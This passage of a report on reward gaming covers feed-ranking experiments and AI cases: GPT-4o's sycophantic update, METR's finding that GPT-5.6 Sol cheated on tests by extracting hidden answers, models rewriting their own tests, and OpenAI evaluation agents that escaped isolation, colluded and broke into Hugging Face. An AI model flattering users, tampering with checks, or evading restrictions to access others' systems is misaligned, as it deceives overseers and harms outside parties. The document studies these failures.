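Turning off a feed's algorithm may have less effect than turning it on. Gauthier and colleagues tested both on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's help. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 1,206 of them had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one.

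Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index (95 percent interval 0.04 to 0.21) compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. The effects appeared mainly among Republicans and independents. There was no detectable change in which party people supported, how they felt about the other party or how satisfied they were with life.

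Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on opinions. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because of the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed people more posts from political activists, and users who had just switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. Someone who later returns to the chronological feed still sees posts from the accounts they followed.

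This offers a new explanation for the Facebook results, since nearly everyone there had used the algorithm for years before researchers turned it off. But people who had chosen X's chronological feed may differ in other ways from those who hadn't. The result held after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other measured differences, but they couldn't adjust for traits such as a wish to control what one sees.

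The experiment also doesn't show that ranking for engagement caused the shift. The algorithm chose more engaging posts, averaging about 13,200 likes compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed, but it also favoured conservative posts. Gauthier and colleagues say its effects depend on the platform owner's preferences. Elon Musk's ownership can't be the whole explanation, though, because an earlier study found a tilt to the right before he bought the company. Still, the same engagement objective on another platform, with different users and posts, might produce a tilt to the left or none at all.

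### Moving hostile posts up and down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only one kind of content in X's feed. Their browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The researchers classified a post as hostile if it had at least four of them. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the experiment.

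The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 people, who used their feeds normally for the first three days. For the remaining week, the extension moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's feeds. The control groups kept their normal feeds.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| People in the experiment, with controls | 727 | 529 |
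| Change in hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards, out of 100 | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| 95 percent interval for warmth | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Anger while using the feed, out of 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth with about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The comparison may make the change sound more lasting than it was. They measured warmth the day after the experiment, and the effects on anger and sadness had already disappeared by then. The intervals also nearly reach zero. Removing most hostile posts and adding a few had effects of about the same size, so the data are too imprecise to show how much exposure it takes to change people's feelings.

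A researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain thinks the experiment helps explain why earlier results were mixed, because changing how much people see from each political side often does little, while changing how much hostility they see has a measurable effect. The researcher also warns that the experiment took place during a heated election campaign, among people whose feeds were already full of politics.

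Ranking for engagement does not necessarily favour hostile posts over other political posts. In this study, political posts got more engagement than non-political ones, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. An engagement ranker might therefore spread hostility mainly by showing people more political posts. However, X's algorithm had already selected all the posts in this comparison, which may have hidden a difference. If the algorithm selects only posts with high predicted engagement, the hostile and moderate posts it selects will tend to have similar engagement.

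### Ranking by something else

Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant drop in engagement when people saw fewer hostile posts, and suggest that any effect would be small. But people reposted 0.46 percent of what they saw instead of 0.74 percent, a fall of 38 percent, and liked 4.15 percent instead of 4.96 percent, a fall of 16 percent. These falls could be due to chance in a study of this size, but the study can't rule out a loss that a company would care about. Kuaishou, for example, pays attention to a 0.1 percent difference in app time.

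Platforms can run much larger trials. Tom Cunningham and others reviewed the public evidence in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), after a workshop with people from industry and universities. They concluded that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people coming back, but that adding quality scores or surveys about individual posts can bring them back more often. They also found evidence that approval from different kinds of people is a useful sign of quality.

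Ranking posts by agreement across political groups can produce a different order from ranking them by total likes. Suppose one post gets 90 likes from the left and 4 from the right, while another gets 40 from each. The first has more total likes, 94 to 80, but a geometric mean gives it a score of 19 and the second a score of 40. The plasma controller's reward used a geometric mean to stop the controller sacrificing one target for another. With this score, a post needs support from both sides to rank highly. It could still be trivial or false, since both sides may like a cute animal or believe the same rumour.

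It is harder to establish whether a loss of engagement lasts. YouTube's loss from demoting tabloid-style videos was temporary, and Facebook saw no loss when it stopped giving points for angry-face reactions, but both accounts come from the companies, and neither change replaced engagement as the main objective. Cunningham and others also found that ranking changes rarely affect well-being or polarisation enough for a typical experiment to measure. A company could therefore adopt better signals and keep its users without having proof that society had benefited.

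### Unwanted posts and changed opinions

There is direct evidence that engagement ranking shows people things they say they don't want, but only for political posts. It comes mainly from the 806 Twitter users' responses to the first few tweets in their feeds. Engagement was a flawed proxy for which political tweets those users said they wanted, and ranking by it moved their feeds further from those stated wishes. Survey answers are also a proxy, since someone may say they want less political argument and still be glad to have read some of it.

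The evidence that ranking changes people's politics is mixed:

| Change to the feed | Participants | Exposure | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted instead of balanced videos | Nearly 9,000 | One sitting | Little |
| Fewer like-minded sources on Facebook | 23,377 | 2020 campaign | None detected |
| X's algorithm switched on | 1,206 | Seven weeks | Opinions moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right |
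| X's algorithm switched off | 3,759 | Seven weeks | None detected |
| Fewer or more hostile posts on X | 1,256 | One week | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party |

The two experiments on X with positive results are good evidence that feeds can have political effects, but the effects were small on average and come from one platform. One experiment changed opinions on current events but not feelings about the other party, while the other did change those feelings. Neither supports the claim that feeds turn ordinary viewers into extremists.

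None of these experiments changed only the ranking objective. Switching to a chronological feed removes ranking for engagement, but it also removes personalisation, posts from strangers and any preference the platform's owner has built in. To measure how much the engagement reward contributes, a platform would have to train one ranker on engagement and another on what people say they value, keep everything else the same, and follow the users of each for months.

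## What do language models trained by reinforcement learning add to the case?

The feed experiments could not isolate the effect of the reward, and there is almost no public record of robots in service. Language models provide a more direct test of whether specification gaming carries over from games to products. If it does, it should appear in them, because developers train them with RL at great scale, hundreds of millions of people use them, and some work as agents that run commands and edit files on real computers. Many also write out their reasoning before they act, which gives researchers a record they don't have for walking robots or feeds, though it isn't always a reliable guide to why a model did something.

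Dharna and colleagues argue that training a model on much of the internet, which one might hope would teach it what people want, has not solved the problem of reward gaming and can make it worse.

### A chatbot rewarded for approval

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy.

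During RL training, the model writes responses and several reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

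Suppose a user plans to quit their job for a business that has no customers. In this invented example, a frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20 percent of the total, the frank reply scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.58. If it makes up half, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.65. The flattering reply comes out ahead once approval makes up more than about 43 percent of the total.

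OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, but none measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. That test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the new reward used. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

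By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

The three questions about YouTube's clicks have fairly clear answers here. Users approved of the new version, but OpenAI judged the result to be bad and withdrew the update. Its published guide to model behaviour had already discouraged sycophancy, so what it wanted was on record. The episode also connects the recommender cases to RL, because OpenAI used approval as a proxy, much as YouTube had used clicks, but used it to reward an RL policy.

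How much of the change came from the thumbs ratings is less certain. The update also altered how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed. OpenAI had first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). It could have settled the question by training the same update without the thumbs ratings, but its account describes no such test. In that account, OpenAI raises concerns about mental health and emotional dependence but does not report that anyone was harmed.

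A laboratory experiment shows that rewarding the responses people prefer can have this effect without the other changes. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models with a reward model built from people's choices between responses. They then tested whether the models kept to correct answers when a user disagreed. The sycophancy rate rose from 33–36 percent to 66–72 percent.

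The models' helpfulness scores rose by more than 70 percent at the same time. The robot arm that learned to open the wrong drawer had also improved at its task. A penalty for moving away from the starting model reduced sycophancy to between 52 and 58 percent, but it also lowered helpfulness by about nine points.

### Agents that cheat on their tasks

Any language model can flatter, but agents that write and run code can also tamper with whatever checks their work. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, found so much tampering by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it couldn't say how capable the model was.

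METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. It counts as cheating any behaviour that raises the score by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depends heavily on how it treats those attempts:

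| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR also warns that the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

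The scores in METR's test were not used to train the model, so the test shows a habit the model already had. OpenAI has since described how such habits can form. In its technical report on an incident in July 2026, OpenAI gives the example of an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI also found that cheating became more common during some of its training runs. It says it has fixed most of the loopholes it has seen, but that it is hard to draw a line between cheating and the shortcuts developers often want an agent to find.

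Models are more likely to cheat when they get little reward from attempting the task honestly. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models on programming problems and allowed them to rewrite the tests that decided their reward. At first the models often rewrote the tests, but their own programs still failed the new ones. They then went back to trying to solve the problems. When that seldom worked, they returned to rewriting the tests, this time so that any program would pass.

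On easier problems, one of the two models kept solving honestly, while the other solved fewer and went back to cheating. Limiting how many correct solutions counted towards training made both models cheat sooner. Wu and Tang acknowledge that real coding systems don't usually let a model edit its own tests, and that removing this permission is simpler than most other remedies.

A general model can also carry a habit of cheating from one task to another, whereas the boat-race agent's trick worked only in its lagoon. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained two large open models on coding tasks with many different loopholes. The models learned to exploit them and then cheated more often on unfamiliar tasks, including a test against a chess program. The effect was weaker outside coding, and the models often tried one trick and then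 gave up. Partway through training, the researchers added an instruction never to cheat. The models briefly complied but soon cheated again because the reward still favoured it.

Yudelson and Ivanov found essentially no other bad behaviour in these models. They contrast this with a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models that learned to cheat in coding environments from the company's real training also sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' aims. The Anthropic team had first trained its models on documents describing the cheats, which might have led the models to treat cheating as part of a malicious character. A later attempt to reproduce the result with open models found plenty of cheating but only inconsistent signs of anything worse. The evidence that models learn to exploit flawed rewards is therefore much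 firmer than the evidence that this makes them misbehave more generally.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents cheating on a test broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone without internet access. Some got around these restrictions and began to exchange messages. Between 11 and 13 July, they obtained credentials and some private data from Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in.

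METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, and these agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few agents refused to take part.

OpenAI's report says that the agents were searching online for solutions to their tasks. METR judged that most of the effort went into finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked, and this explanation fits the details better. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, so there was no real solution to copy, and they had already found a way to produce the answers the scorer expected. But they had read that the scorer would also check how they got those answers, and they were looking for a way to pass that check.

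OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that the agents did all this without improving their scores. The post compares the incident with the boat race, where circling did raise the boat's score. Because the break-in didn't raise the agents' scores, it wasn't specification gaming by a strict definition. It is better described as a habit of gaming that training had rewarded, which the agents applied to a check that didn't exist.

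The impossible tasks seem to have mattered a great deal. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from those 198. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. This fits Wu and Tang's finding that models turn to cheating when honest work isn't rewarded.

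Unlike nearly all the earlier cases of gaming, this one did damage outside the developer's own systems. It shows that training rewards can encourage behaviour that affects people who never agreed to take part in a test. But the evidence about training comes from OpenAI alone. METR's investigators spent six days at the company and did not examine how the behaviour arose. They relied heavily on AI tools, which METR describes as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 long transcripts.

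The incident also happened during an evaluation, with many of the safeguards that protect OpenAI's products switched off. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, attributes roughly 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. In later tests, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. How often they would still attack depends on the original rate. If 5 percent of runs had involved an attack, for example, a hundredfold drop would still leave attacks in one run in 2,000.

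### Systems with fewer ways to act

Robots and recommender systems mostly can't do what these agents did. A walking policy or a recommender can't run commands on another company's computers, however much doing so would increase its reward. These systems also usually learn only one task, so they have less opportunity to carry a habit of cheating into unrelated tasks.

The software that builds these systems may have more freedom than the systems themselves. The coding results apply more to the language-model agents that redesign YouTube's recommender than to the recommender itself. Such an agent could score better by exploiting a weakness in the experiment that measures its success, though YouTube's engineers have not reported this happening.

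Sycophancy is more relevant to feeds because it didn't need a wide range of actions. GPT-4o could only choose words, but still won approval in a way its developer didn't want. A feed can likewise please people by choosing posts that confirm what they already think. This may be harder to catch than sycophancy in a chatbot, because a user can recognise absurd praise in a single reply, while the slant in a selection of ordinary posts may become noticeable only over weeks.

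Both OpenAI cases weaken the argument that testing will catch such problems in time, because people noticed warning signs and the company didn't act on them soon enough. Expert testers had doubts about GPT-4o before its release. In late May, more than a month before the Hugging Face break-in, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet.

The ExploitGym agents had no safe way to exit an impossible task and rarely gave up, so a fallback like the cooling controller's switch to an older system might have helped. OpenAI now says it is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and rewarding them for doing so.
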